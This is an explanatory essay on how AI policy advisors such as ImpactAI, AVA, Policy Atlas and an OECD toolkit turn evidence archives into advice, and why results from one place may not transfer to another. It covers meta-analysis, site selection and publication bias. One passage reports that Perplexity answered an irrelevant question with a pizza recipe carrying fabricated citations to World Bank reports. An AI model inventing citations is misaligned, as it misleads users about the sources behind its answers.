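# When AI policy advisors can recommend an intervention that worked somewhere else

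## From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

An AI policy advisor is a system that answers a policy question by retrieving past interventions and writing a recommendation or summary from them. An intervention is anything a government, school or charity does to change something, such as a cash grant or a vaccination drive, and the outcome is what they hope to change. The advisor works from an archive of studies, reports or past cases. The World Bank's ImpactAI, for instance, draws on more than 15,000 randomised trials and displays an "average across studies". The source is the place where someone studied an intervention, and the target is the place where someone now wants to use it. The two are rarely the same, so nearly every recommendation applies evidence from one place to another.

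That step can fail even when the evidence from the first place is correct. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme of feeding, health measures and nutrition lessons for pregnant mothers covered rural districts with about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell, and the funder's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then adopted a project modelled on it. After six years, Save the Children UK found as much malnutrition inside the project areas as outside them, although caregivers inside knew more about feeding children. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) argues that nobody had good grounds for expecting a better result, because they had relied on simple induction from success in India to success in Bangladesh.

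### What a trial measures

In a hypothetical example, a town council wants better reading scores and asks an AI advisor what to do. The advisor finds that tutoring succeeded elsewhere. Tutoring raises the average reading score by 10 points in towns with trained tutors and does not change it in towns without them, though the advisor may not discover this. Nobody has told the advisor whether this town has trained tutors.

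The 10 points are a causal effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. A child either gets tutoring this year or doesn't, so nobody can observe the same child's score both ways. A randomised trial gets round this by comparing groups. Researchers assign children at random to tutoring or a control group, then compare the two average scores. Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton explain why this works in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, where they call the result "remarkable". The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the averages, so the trial can estimate the average effect without anyone seeing a single child's effect. Medians don't have this property. The estimate is unbiased in the statistical sense that it would be right on average if the trial were repeated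 endlessly with the same children, but any one trial can still be wrong by chance.

Cartwright's algebra makes it plain whom the result is about. She writes the causal principle at work in a study as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

where u is one participant, Y is the outcome, X is the intervention, a(u) is a baseline, W(u) is the net contribution of other causes, and b(u) is how much the intervention does for that participant. Suppose the treatment group gets X = x and the control group gets X = x′. If the lottery makes X independent of a, b and W, the baselines and the other causes cancel in expectation, which leaves

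average effect = ⟨b(u)⟩ × (x − x′)

with ⟨b(u)⟩ standing for the average of b over the people in the study. For tutoring, X is 1 or 0, so the trial estimates the average of b. In the invented towns that average is 10 where the tutors are trained and 0 where they are not. No term in the algebra refers to anyone outside the study.

An archive usually reports effect sizes or their averages, which are further removed from the children than raw scores are. Because tests use different scales, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores in the invented towns have a standard deviation of 50 points, a gain of 10 points is an effect size of 0.2. Analysts then combine the results of several studies into a pooled average, often giving more weight to the more precise studies.

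Joyce and Cartwright discuss one such number in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*. The What Works Clearinghouse, an American organisation that vets education research for schools, averaged six studies of a literacy programme named Read 180 and got an effect size of 0.15. It converted this into an "improvement index" of +6, the number of percentile ranks an average student could expect to gain. The arithmetic is correct, since on a bell curve a student in the exact middle who gains 0.15 standard deviations lands near the 56th percentile. But the +6 describes students in the six studies, and a head teacher who reads it will naturally apply it to their own students.

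Pooling can also produce an average that fits none of the places studied. Suppose the advisor's archive holds four tutoring trials of equal size, three from towns with trained tutors and one from a town without. The pooled average is 7.5 points. The trials and the average are all correct, but a council that plans for 7.5 points will be wrong whether or not its town has trained tutors.

### Three claims that sound alike

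Cartwright distinguishes three things that people mean when they call an intervention effective: "It works somewhere", "It works in general" and "It will work for us". A good trial directly supports "It works somewhere", but the council needs "It will work for us". People usually try to infer this from "It works in general", often without noticing that they have made a general claim.

A single verb can hide the step from "it worked there" to "it will work here". J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes around the world, reported that cash transfers "can increase school enrolment and attendance". This is true if they did so even once, but Deaton and Cartwright suspect that most readers take it to mean that transfers may well do so in most other places. Rankings encourage the same reading. J-PAL compared programmes by the extra years of schooling gained per 100 dollars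 spent, and reported 11.91 for deworming in Kenya and 0.01 for conditional cash transfers in Mexico. Because the programmes ran in different countries, these figures compare Kenya with Mexico as much as deworming with cash transfers.

Even "It works somewhere" is a narrower claim than it sounds. Joyce and Cartwright explain that a successful trial supports a claim about the intervention's average effect, in expectation, on the people enrolled, compared with whatever the control group received. Some of those people may have done worse because of the intervention. The intervention also looks more effective when the control group receives a weak alternative.

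Advocates of trials can reply that we should run more of them in more varied places. Cartwright agrees that this helps, but how much depends on whether the result is projectable, meaning there is reason to think unobserved cases resemble the observed ones in the respect that matters. One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, because physics gives strong reasons to think them alike. We have no such reason to think all swans are the same colour, so seeing many white ones in a London park doesn't show that all swans are white. In Bertrand Russell's example, a farmer fed his chicken every morning until Christmas, when he wrung her neck. She had concluded that he would keep feeding her, without knowing why he did it, and Deaton and Cartwright remark that a randomised trial would have led her to the same conclusion.

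Generalising is still possible. Conditional cash transfers, which pay families who send their children to school or to a clinic, have worked in many countries, and Deaton and Cartwright think the reasons are easy to see. Most people like money, few object to schooling, and many countries have schools and clinics within reach. The transfers fail where there are no clinics. Even so, 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. "It works" may be a fair summary of that record, but it is too imprecise for a finance ministry to use in a budget.

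What would it take to reach "It will work for us" honestly? Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, looks for the least demanding valid argument and arrives at this one:

1. The intervention can play a causal role in producing the outcome there.
2. If it can do so there, it can do so here.
3. The support factors it needs, meaning the conditions that must be present for it to produce its effect, are present for at least some people here.

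It follows that the intervention will contribute to the outcome for some people here. This conclusion doesn't promise 10 points, and the trial helps only with premise 1. Cartwright calls the big evidence collections "warehouses". Their keepers inspect trials strictly, so they can vouch for premise 1, but she knows of no warehouse that covers premises 2 and 3. For the invented town, premise 3 depends on whether there are trained tutors. A phone call to the schools might settle that, but ten more trials from other towns would not.

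External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, places, times or versions of the intervention. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that a causal claim in social science should take the form "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions that help or hinder the cause. In the paper's fictional example, a laboratory finds that postcards threatening fines raise juror turnout by 10% in one Californian county. It publishes the finding as "Enforcement messages cause juror turnout", which omits γ. The same postcards do nothing in the richer county next door.

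Published research often doesn't state the conditions under which a finding would apply elsewhere. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, coded more than 1,000 randomly sampled articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% touched on external validity, directly or indirectly, but very few contained a dedicated discussion of it. An AI advisor cannot retrieve these conditions from articles that don't state them.

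Deaton and Cartwright also object to how people use the term "external validity". Asking whether a result "has" it treats it as a yes-or-no property, and a no seems to make the study worthless. The invented trials show why that is a mistake. If the claim is that tutoring works in general, a trial that finds a 10-point effect and another that finds nothing contradict each other. But anyone who knows that only one town's tutors had training can learn more from the pair than from two successes.

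### The archive and the town

Real research on tutoring is less tidy. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.42, which is very large for education. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of an individual programme might plausibly fall, ran from −0.31 to 1.16. The paper then narrowed the sample to match what American school districts were trying to do, keeping only programmes in the United States, with results from standardised tests, at a realistic size. The pooled effect fell to 0.21 for programmes with 400 to 999 students and to 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. The last figure is imprecise because few trials are that large. An effect of that size would still be well worth having, but it is less than half of what a district would expect from the overall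 average.

The drop has two possible explanations. Researchers may have left small, disappointing trials unpublished, in which case 0.42 exaggerates what tutoring achieved even where it was studied. Or tutoring may become less effective as programmes grow. Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence for selective reporting. They also found that larger programmes assigned more students to each tutor and gave each student less tutoring, and recent studies suggested that the quality of delivery often slips. Education Week (2025) reports that schools often struggle to reproduce the conditions behind the good results, which include one-to-one or very small-group tutoring at least three times a week, for about 50 hours over a semester.

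An advisor therefore has to ask whether the archive fairly represents what people tried, and whether a true result in the source also holds in the target. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Even if the archive contained every tutoring trial ever run, including the failures, the hypothetical council still wouldn't know whether its own town has trained tutors. A town could also get bad advice despite matching the sources in every respect, if the archive contained only trials that succeeded by chance.

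The two faults can make each other worse, though. If the failed trial among the four invented ones had never been published, the pooled average would rise from 7.5 to 10 points. The archive would also lose its only sign that the training of tutors matters, so the advisor would have no reason to ask the council about it.

A recommendation is safe, as the term is used here, when the expected result in the target setting and the harm if that expectation is wrong are known well enough to justify acting, even if they are not certain. Joyce and Cartwright similarly ask schools what must be in place locally for an intervention to deliver good enough results, and whether the gains are worth the expected costs.

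The answer depends on what the council stands to lose. Without trained tutors, the invented programme doesn't lower reading scores, but it uses up money and perhaps lessons in other subjects. A council that can stop after one term might reasonably try tutoring on weak evidence. One that has to sign a five-year contract, and close a library to pay for it, should first find out whether it has trained tutors. Cartwright stresses that people go wrong both by adopting programmes that won't work for them and by rejecting programmes that would. If the town does have trained tutors and the council turns the programme down, its children miss a 10-point gain.

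## How current AI advisors turn an archive into advice

Four systems show how current advisors get from a question to an answer, and whether any step would bring up something like the council's tutors. The World Bank runs two of them. *ImpactAI* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster still in uncorrected proof, describes the first. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the second, AVA, which is short for "AI + Verified Analysis". Nesta, a British innovation foundation, presents its prototype, Policy Atlas, in *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* documents a system for governments that are writing policy about AI itself.

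| System | Archive | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ImpactAI | More than 15,000 randomised trials | A chart of effects, their average and a cited summary |
| AVA | More than 4,000 World Bank reports | An answer with page citations, or a refusal |
| Policy Atlas | Indexes of over 250 million research publications and about 18 million policy documents | Interventions with scores from 1 to 5 for evidence strength and impact |
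| OECD toolkit | 2,297 policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions, plus OECD publications | Up to three examples from the user's region, or ten worldwide |

ImpactAI works in five stages. It reads the query, retrieves trials, puts their effects on a common scale and averages them, writes an answer, and attaches citations. Before ImpactAI can do this, the Bank has to turn published papers into data.

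### From papers to records

A trial's results are usually in tables inside a PDF, in whatever units the researchers chose. The World Bank's *Extracting experimental data from studies* explains how language models turn these results into records. In its worked example, a 35-page paper reports a trial of cash transfers and farm training in rural Kenya. The software keeps the three tables with the main effects and discards the other nine. It identifies three treatment groups (cash, cash with training, and information only) and compares each with the control group on eight outcomes, which produces 24 estimates.

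The software then converts each estimate into Hedges' g, which is the effect size from the tutoring example with a correction for small samples:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (average with the intervention − average without it) / standard deviation

where N is the number of people in the two groups together. The correction shrinks the effect by about 4% in a trial of 20 people and by less than 0.1% in a trial of 1,000. In the Kenyan example, cash with training raises crop production by 0.31 standard deviations.

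Another language model rereads the paper and scores how well each entry matches it, and the software flags low-scoring entries for people to review. The Bank also compared the software's output with extractions by seven trained annotators and reports that the software is nearly as precise, though papers with many treatment groups remain difficult. The average effect in the database is 0.07 standard deviations, in line with other large collections of trials. The Bank reasonably takes this as evidence that extraction adds no systematic bias, although the comparison can't reveal a bias that all the collections share.

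Each record also lists the country, the population, and who delivered the intervention, how, and for how long. A tutoring record could therefore mention that the tutors had training, if the paper reports it. But none of the fields the Bank lists would indicate that the effect depended on the training.

National officials submit descriptions of their own policies to the OECD's archive of policy initiatives, and the OECD says openly that it doesn't vet these policies for effectiveness. The toolkit doesn't rank or endorse the policies it displays either. A government that finds an example there can't assume that the policy worked even in the country that adopted it.

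### Searching by topic and by region

In Wang's example, a team asks about cash transfers and women's empowerment in South Asia. ImpactAI splits the question into an intervention, an outcome and a region, then looks for studies whose records match. It searches by meaning as well as by exact wording, so it can find relevant papers that use different terms.

Region matters more in the OECD toolkit. A government picks a priority, such as AI training for public servants, and the system finds documents with similar content. Three language models then judge whether each document substantively addresses the priority. The system keeps a document if at least two models return a confident yes and drops it if all three return a no. An OECD analyst reviews the rest. The OECD has not yet calibrated the models against a fixed set of human judgements. Even perfectly accurate results would show only that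 a document is about the right subject.

Among equally relevant documents, the toolkit favours those from the user's own United Nations regional group. If no document from that group passes, it can use documents from anywhere in the world. Officials the OECD interviewed had wanted something like this. They valued examples from geographically or institutionally comparable countries more than long summaries without context.

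A shared region is only a rough sign that two countries are comparable, though. The UN's regional groups are partly diplomatic, so Australia is grouped with Western Europe, while its neighbour Indonesia is in the Asia-Pacific group with countries as different as Singapore and Afghanistan. India and Bangladesh are also both in that group, so a regional filter would have favoured the Tamil Nadu nutrition programme that Bangladesh copied without success.

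The toolkit also names the organisation responsible for a policy, where appropriate, so that governments can contact each other. This may help more, because an official who ran the policy might know what it depended on, even if the document doesn't mention it.

### Averaging the effects

Once ImpactAI has retrieved its trials, it calculates an average effect. The simplest method assumes that every trial measures the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. A World Bank blog post calls this assumption often implausible, because studies take place in specific contexts. ImpactAI instead uses a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, training material from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, writes the model as

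yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the result of trial i and μ is the average of the true effects. The term uᵢ is the distance between that average and the true effect in trial i, and εᵢ is chance error. The model assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve with variance τ² (tau squared), so a larger τ² means that the effects differ more from place to place.

In the standard version, each trial receives a weight of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), where sᵢ is the trial's standard error, a measure of how far chance may have moved its result, and τ² is the variance of the true effect between places. The precise trials dominate the average when effects barely differ between places, but all the trials count almost equally when effects differ a lot, because even a very precise trial describes only one place.

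The four invented tutoring trials found gains of 10, 10, 10 and 0 points. Suppose each has a standard error of 2.5. The variance of the four results is 25, and chance accounts for 2.5² = 6.25 of it, which leaves an estimate of 18.75 for τ². The average gain is 7.5 points, with a standard error of √(25/4) = 2.5, so the 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 to 12.4 points.

A council could easily read that interval as the range of gains to expect in its own town. In fact it is the range of plausible values for the average across towns. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* observes that researchers, too, usually focus on the average and its confidence interval. For a single new town, the council needs the prediction interval, which was very wide for the real tutoring trials. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, call it a useful device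 for presenting how much effects vary between studies. It combines the uncertainty about the average with the variation between towns:

7.5 ± 1.96 × √(2.5² + 18.75) = 7.5 ± 9.8

The range is therefore about −2 to 17 points. With only four trials, more careful formulas make it wider still.

Even this calculation treats the council's town as another random draw from the same bell curve, but the towns in the invented example fall into two groups, those with trained tutors and those without. The lecture slides *What are we modeling* (2025) give the formula for an extension called meta-regression, which replaces the single average with a prediction based on each study's features. If the archive recorded whether the tutors had training, this model could predict 10 points for towns with trained tutors and 0 for towns without, although a single failed trial would be weak evidence for the 0. Someone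 would still have to tell the system whether the council's town has trained tutors.

### From the average to the user

In ImpactAI's last two stages, a language model writes a summary using only the retrieved papers, and the system links each claim to its source. The World Bank homepage shows an example with eight trials from countries including Niger, the Philippines and Malawi, which have an average effect size of 0.14. Wang writes that if the search finds too little evidence, ImpactAI reports this and doesn't extrapolate.

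ImpactAI leaves its users to judge whether the result holds in the target. Each source record shows the country, design and population so that the team can open the paper and "look into contextual fit". This helps more than an average alone, but the team has to know what to look for. The developers evaluate whether the system retrieves the right studies, reports them accurately, and standardises and averages their effects properly. A system could do well on all of these and still give the council an average that is wrong for its town.

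The World Bank has known about this gap. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written when the Bank expected to launch ImpactAI in spring 2025, left "the context and mechanisms behind successful interventions" to future versions. In 2026, Wang still lists support for questions about external validity among the next steps.

The World Bank's *Unlocking the Power of Science and AI for Development Impact* (2025) promotes ImpactAI as an assistant that makes global evidence "decision-ready". But the Bank's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) states that the assistant's coverage is partial, its outputs are for information only, and users alone are responsible for verifying them. Many software companies use similar disclaimers, but a minister who hears "decision-ready" may not realise how much work remains.

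### Scoring the evidence

Policy Atlas covers much more than trials, so it has to separate strong evidence from weak. The user enters a question, chooses sources and can filter by date, geography and research method. Language models screen the documents for relevance and pick out the interventions and their reported or proposed outcomes. A model then gives each intervention two scores from 1 to 5, with a short explanation.

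Nesta's scale for evidence strength runs from 1 for anecdote to 5 for a robust randomised trial with a large sample. Its scale for predicted impact runs from 1 for speculative claims to 5 for strong causal evidence. Both scales therefore largely measure the quality of the evidence. A large trial that found a tiny benefit could get a 5 on each, which might surprise a user who takes "impact" to mean the size of the effect.

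A high score for evidence strength can be correct and still mislead a council, because it measures how strong the study is, regardless of whether the council's town resembles the one studied. A large, well-run trial in a town with trained tutors deserves a 5, even when the council reading about it has no trained tutors. Filtering by geography would help only if the towns in one area had similar tutors.

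Nesta says the automated scoring is at an early stage and wants the finished tool to include guidance on applying interventions in a specific context. It plans to test whether the system retrieves relevant documents, extracts information accurately and reaches the same conclusions as experts. The comparison with experts could expose bad advice about using an intervention in a new place, if the experts consider local conditions. Nesta also expects that people who know the field will always need to validate the results.

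### Citing sources and declining to answer

AVA does the most to show that its sources support its answers. One AI agent splits the question into smaller ones, others search the library, and another model drafts a reply. A verification model then checks the draft sentence by sentence and calculates coverage (the share of claims directly supported by the documents) and agreement (how consistent independent sources are). If either score is too low, or the evidence is too sparse or contradictory, AVA replies that it doesn't know, explains why and suggests other ways to ask. Otherwise the user gets an answer with citations that link to the highlighted passages in the reports.

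This kind of refusal, or abstention, prevents some serious errors. Karnatak and colleagues compared AVA with two commercial systems, giving each the same 300 World Bank documents and asking 92 questions. Some had nothing to do with the documents, such as a request for a pizza recipe. AVA declined 11 questions, including all the irrelevant ones. Perplexity, with its web search switched off, declined none and gave a pizza recipe with fabricated citations to World Bank reports.

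But coverage and agreement both compare an answer with documents. If a report states that tutoring raised reading scores by 10 points in another town, AVA can repeat the claim and cite the correct page, and the citation will be correct even if the council has no trained tutors. If several reports describe similar successes, agreement goes up. AVA's published description includes no step that compares conditions in the source with conditions in the target. The library may well contain a helpful report on the target country, but the user would probably have to ask about conditions there.

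How often AVA abstains also depends heavily on the size of its library. When the library held about 50 reports, AVA declined between 40% and 70% of questions. In July 2025 the team expanded it to more than 4,000 reports without changing the threshold for answering, and the rate fell below 10%. Much of that drop is desirable, because the new reports contained answers that had been missing. But it also suggests that AVA abstains mostly when it lacks documents. It would need a different test to decline questions because the evidence may not apply in the target setting.

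Karnatak and colleagues studied five months of AVA's use, during which 2,259 registrants in 116 countries asked 3,797 questions. They also interviewed 20 users, most of whom welcomed its refusals to answer. One described "I don't know" as half of the answer, and some took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research or rephrased the question. Others found the refusals unhelpful or rude, and one threatened to use Google instead.

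Another interviewee looked for information about one region and received material about a different one. The interviewee called the material great, but wanted AVA to report that it had found nothing for the requested region and to prompt for more details. That would come close to what the council needs, because users could see when the evidence came from a different place.

Users trusted the citations. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees gave them the top rating for usefulness, and none reported a mismatch between a claim and its source. Interviewees tended to check citations when a claim was surprising or contained a number. To explain why disclosing AI use matters less outside academia, one interviewee imagined being able to "lift the whole document and implement it here", perhaps with one or two changes. That user would not learn from checking the citations which changes to make.

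The study's best-known result, that sustained use of AVA went with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved each week, is weak evidence that AVA saves time. The researchers randomly assigned registrants to immediate access or a waiting list and found no significant difference in time saved between the two groups. The 2.4 to 3.9 hours come from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once, and people who choose to return may differ from the rest in many ways. The published regression results imply that, on the lower estimates, the time returning users reported saving with AI tools fell from 5.5 hours a week at the start to 4.6 at the end, while for one-time users it fell from 4.9 to 2.2. The 2.4 hours is the gap between returning and one-time users at the end.

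The World Bank's Institute for Economic Development, which offers AVA, promises that the system will tell users when its library doesn't cover their question. A library full of tutoring studies would easily cover the council's question. Adding more studies would make the system less likely to refuse, but the council could still receive a well-cited recommendation without anyone having asked about its tutors.

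## How failures go missing from the archive

An advisor can retrieve only what is in its archive. Before the council's advisor can find a tutoring programme, a town has to adopt it, someone has to evaluate it, and someone has to publish the result. Some collections admit a programme only if someone has called it a success. Failures can go missing at any of these points, and so can towns where tutoring was never tried but would have failed.

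People often confuse three errors. Site selection bias arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a programme are those where it works unusually well or badly. It can distort even an archive that holds every result. Publication bias arises when a study's findings affect whether it is published. Survivorship bias arises when people learn only from cases that remain visible because they succeeded. Unpublished trials are one cause, but there are others. For example, a council that drops tutoring after a bad year may also take down the web page and lose the staff who could have explained what went wrong.

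### One hundred towns

Suppose 100 towns try tutoring, and only 20 of them have trained tutors. As before, tutoring adds 10 points in those 20 towns and nothing in the other 80, so the average gain across all 100 is 2 points. Evaluators report success in 90% of the towns with trained tutors and, by chance, in 10% of the others.

| | Trained tutors | No trained tutors | All towns |
|---|---|---|---|
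| Reported success | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Reported failure | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An archive that keeps only the successes holds 26 towns. Their true average gain is (18 × 10 + 8 × 0) / 26, or 6.9 points, more than three times the average across all 100. The average gain reported in the archive would probably be even larger, since eight of the towns are included only because chance made a useless programme look effective.

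Leaving out failures also removes the evidence that trained tutors matter. The full table shows that tutoring succeeded in 90% of towns with trained tutors and 10% of towns without them. In an archive of successes, the rate is 100% for both groups. An advisor might still notice that 18 of the 26 towns had trained tutors, if the reports mention it. But a second country would also have 18 successes with trained tutors and 8 without if 36 towns had them, 16 didn't, and tutoring succeeded in half of each group. The two countries would produce the same archive, although training makes a great difference in the first and none in the second.

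Retrieving more successes doesn't help. If 1,000 towns had tried tutoring in the same proportions, the archive would hold 260 successes, and their true average gain would still be 6.9 points. The advisor would only look more certain, because the confidence interval would shrink and more reports would agree. AI agents that store only their own successful runs and consult them later face the same problem.

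### Where programmes start

Every town in the invented country tried tutoring, but a real programme starts in a few places, and its organisers rarely choose them at random. Some of the best evidence on how much the choice of places matters comes from trials of letters sent to households by Opower, an American company that works with utilities. Each two-page letter compares a household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these letters had covered 8.6 million households.

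Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested how well the first ten trials of Opower's letters predicted the results of the next 101. Opower supplied results from every trial, so publication bias can't explain what Allcott found. The first ten trials were also a much better basis for prediction than most policies have, because they covered about 508,000 households in different parts of the country and the letters were nearly the same everywhere.

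At those ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott first worked out which households saved more. Homes with electric heating, for example, saved about one percentage point more than others. Allcott then adjusted the 1.7% in two ways. One raised or lowered it according to how the average home at the later sites differed from the average home at the first ten. The other reweighted the original households so that their average characteristics matched those of the later sites.

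The two methods predicted savings of 1.92% and 1.67%. The later sites saved 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by a third to a half. In a national programme, this error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The first adjustment made the prediction worse. More of the later homes had electric heating (36%, against 12% at the first ten sites), which should have raised the savings. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site had no positive correlation with the results.

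Some of the decline occurred because utilities often chose to start with households that used a lot of electricity, which had more to save. Each new group a utility added to the programme saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the group before it.

Other causes were accidental. Opower's founders had little idea where the letters would work best, and they approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until they had seen early results and faced stricter conservation rules, and their customers responded less. The utilities' characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

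An advisor can't correct for this by reducing every early estimate by a standard amount, because selection can also make a programme look less effective than it would be elsewhere. An organisation that is keen to test new programmes may already have several good ones, which leaves less for another to achieve.

Allcott found signs of similar selection in other fields. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients there. In microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, only about 2% of the 1,903 lenders in a global database had taken part in randomised trials. The participating lenders were older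 and larger than the rest and had fewer staff per borrower.

Even an archive limited to randomised trials, like ImpactAI's, therefore contains a selected set of sites. Randomising within a site makes the comparison there fair, but it doesn't make the site typical. In the Opower trials, for example, households were randomly assigned to receive letters, but the utilities that joined were not chosen at random.

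Allcott points out that this isn't a reason to give up on trials. For Opower, trial results from other sites were a better guide to a site's true effect than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself, although before-and-after comparisons, which need no control group, are cheaper and could cover more places.

### Which results appear, and under what label

Even when someone evaluates a programme, the result may not be published. In 1990 the epidemiologist Kay Dickersin helped establish that studies with positive or statistically significant findings were more likely to appear in print, as Catalog of Bias' *Kay Dickersin* (2026) recounts. Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026) questions the common assumption that peer review, or researchers' expectations of it, causes this bias.

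To measure how far missing results distort an archive, researchers need a complete record for comparison. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained one from two teams that run nudges for American federal and local governments. A nudge is an attempt to change behaviour without bans or significant financial incentives, for instance by simplifying a letter or sending a reminder. Both teams had kept the results of every trial since 2015. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with published trials from two earlier reviews, applying the same selection rules to both groups.

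| | Published trials | Nudge units' full record |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | About 505,000 | About 23.5 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average effect, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The effect is the rise in the share of people who do what the nudge encourages, such as getting vaccinated. An advisor that retrieved only the published trials would predict a rise six times as large as the government teams achieved.

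Sample size helps to explain how this happens. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a trial needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The median published nudge had so few participants that its trial had that chance only if the true effect was at least 6.3 points. One standard error was therefore about 2.25 points, and an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the nudge really added 1.4 points, its trial could reach that threshold only if chance made the estimate more than three times the true effect. For the median nudge in the government trials, the threshold was about 0.6 points, so a realistic effect could pass it without much luck.

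DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely as others to be published. They calculate that the published average would be 3.9 points without this selection, so selective publication explains 60% to 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. In the published trials, 28% of the nudges involved personal contact, while the government teams relied mostly on emails, letters and postcards.

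The government teams did not repeat the published nudges exactly, so journals may have favoured lucky results, nudges that truly work better than most, or both. DellaVigna and Linos say their data can't separate these explanations. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), an analysis that includes 123 nudge trials with more than 20 million people, also examines reasons other than publication why an intervention's measured effect varies between evaluations.

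DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median academic predicted 4.0 points and the median practitioner 1.95. One plausible explanation is that the academics had learned mainly from published trials, while the practitioners, who run nudges themselves, had also seen the ones that did little.

Large trials offer some protection against the bias that missing results cause. In a supplement, DellaVigna and Linos report that, of the 126 government trials, they knew of only 16 that had been written up as academic papers. Insignificant results seemed to be missing from this group too, yet its average effect was 0.97 points, slightly below the 1.4 for all 126. When estimates contain little chance error and effects vary little between trials, selecting the significant ones doesn't raise the average by much.

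Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. The failed nutrition project in Bangladesh could have entered an archive of successes if its evaluators had measured only what caregivers knew about feeding children.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of no meaningful effect, which papers are still too quick to do, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026). Suppose a small tutoring trial finds a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, so tutoring may have had no effect, or it may have helped nearly as much as it did in the best towns. If the archive records only "no effect", the advisor can't tell this trial from a large one that ruled out a useful gain.

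### Getting the failures back

Dickersin also helped set up a remedy, one of the earliest trial registries, which listed trials in pregnancy and newborn care. A registry is most useful when researchers add each trial before they know its result.

A registry can help even if it contains no results. Suppose one lists all 100 tutoring towns and identifies those with trained tutors. If the archive holds every success, tutoring must have failed in any listed town that is missing from the archive. The council can then work out that tutoring succeeded in 18 of the 20 towns with trained tutors and in 8 of the 80 without.

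That reasoning doesn't hold when successes go missing too, and in economics many successes and failures do. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses from 317 studies that economists registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had publicly available results. Of those results, 64% were null, and the paper found little evidence that null results were more likely than others to be missing.

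This is partly good news, because if results go missing regardless of what they are, the archive shrinks without becoming biased toward successes. It doesn't overturn the finding about nudges, though, because the two studies counted different things. One paper can report many hypotheses, so a trial might be published because of one significant result and also report several null ones. An advisor that extracts only a paper's main findings could miss null results that the researchers did publish.

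In an experiment, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that contacting researchers directly about missing results raised the share of hypotheses with available results by only 6.2 percentage points, and that raising awareness had no significant effect. Registration also does little about site selection, because a registry of trials can't list the places where nobody ran one.

Another remedy is to use patterns in the published results to estimate what is missing. Among the published nudge papers, more than four times as many had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos used a statistical model to estimate from such patterns how many trials with insignificant results went unpublished. In effect, the model counts each published insignificant trial as about ten.

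The corrected average depends on a handful of trials and on the choice of model. It is 3.9 points with a standard error of 1.9, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.6 points. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos corrected the average for the same 26 published trials to 3.2 points and concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. This kind of correction also needs some statistically insignificant results, so it can't be used on an archive that contains only successes. It would not have helped with Opower either, because no trials were missing there.

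When can anyone recover the truth from selected data? Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give exact conditions. Let X be the intervention, Y the outcome, and S = 1 mean that a case is in the archive. The archive reveals P(y | x, S = 1), the probability of an outcome among archived cases that received x. The advisor wants P(y | x), the same probability among all cases. Without outside data, it can recover this only if

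Y is independent of S, given X

so that, among cases with the same intervention, the outcome has no connection with getting into the archive. The two probabilities are then equal.

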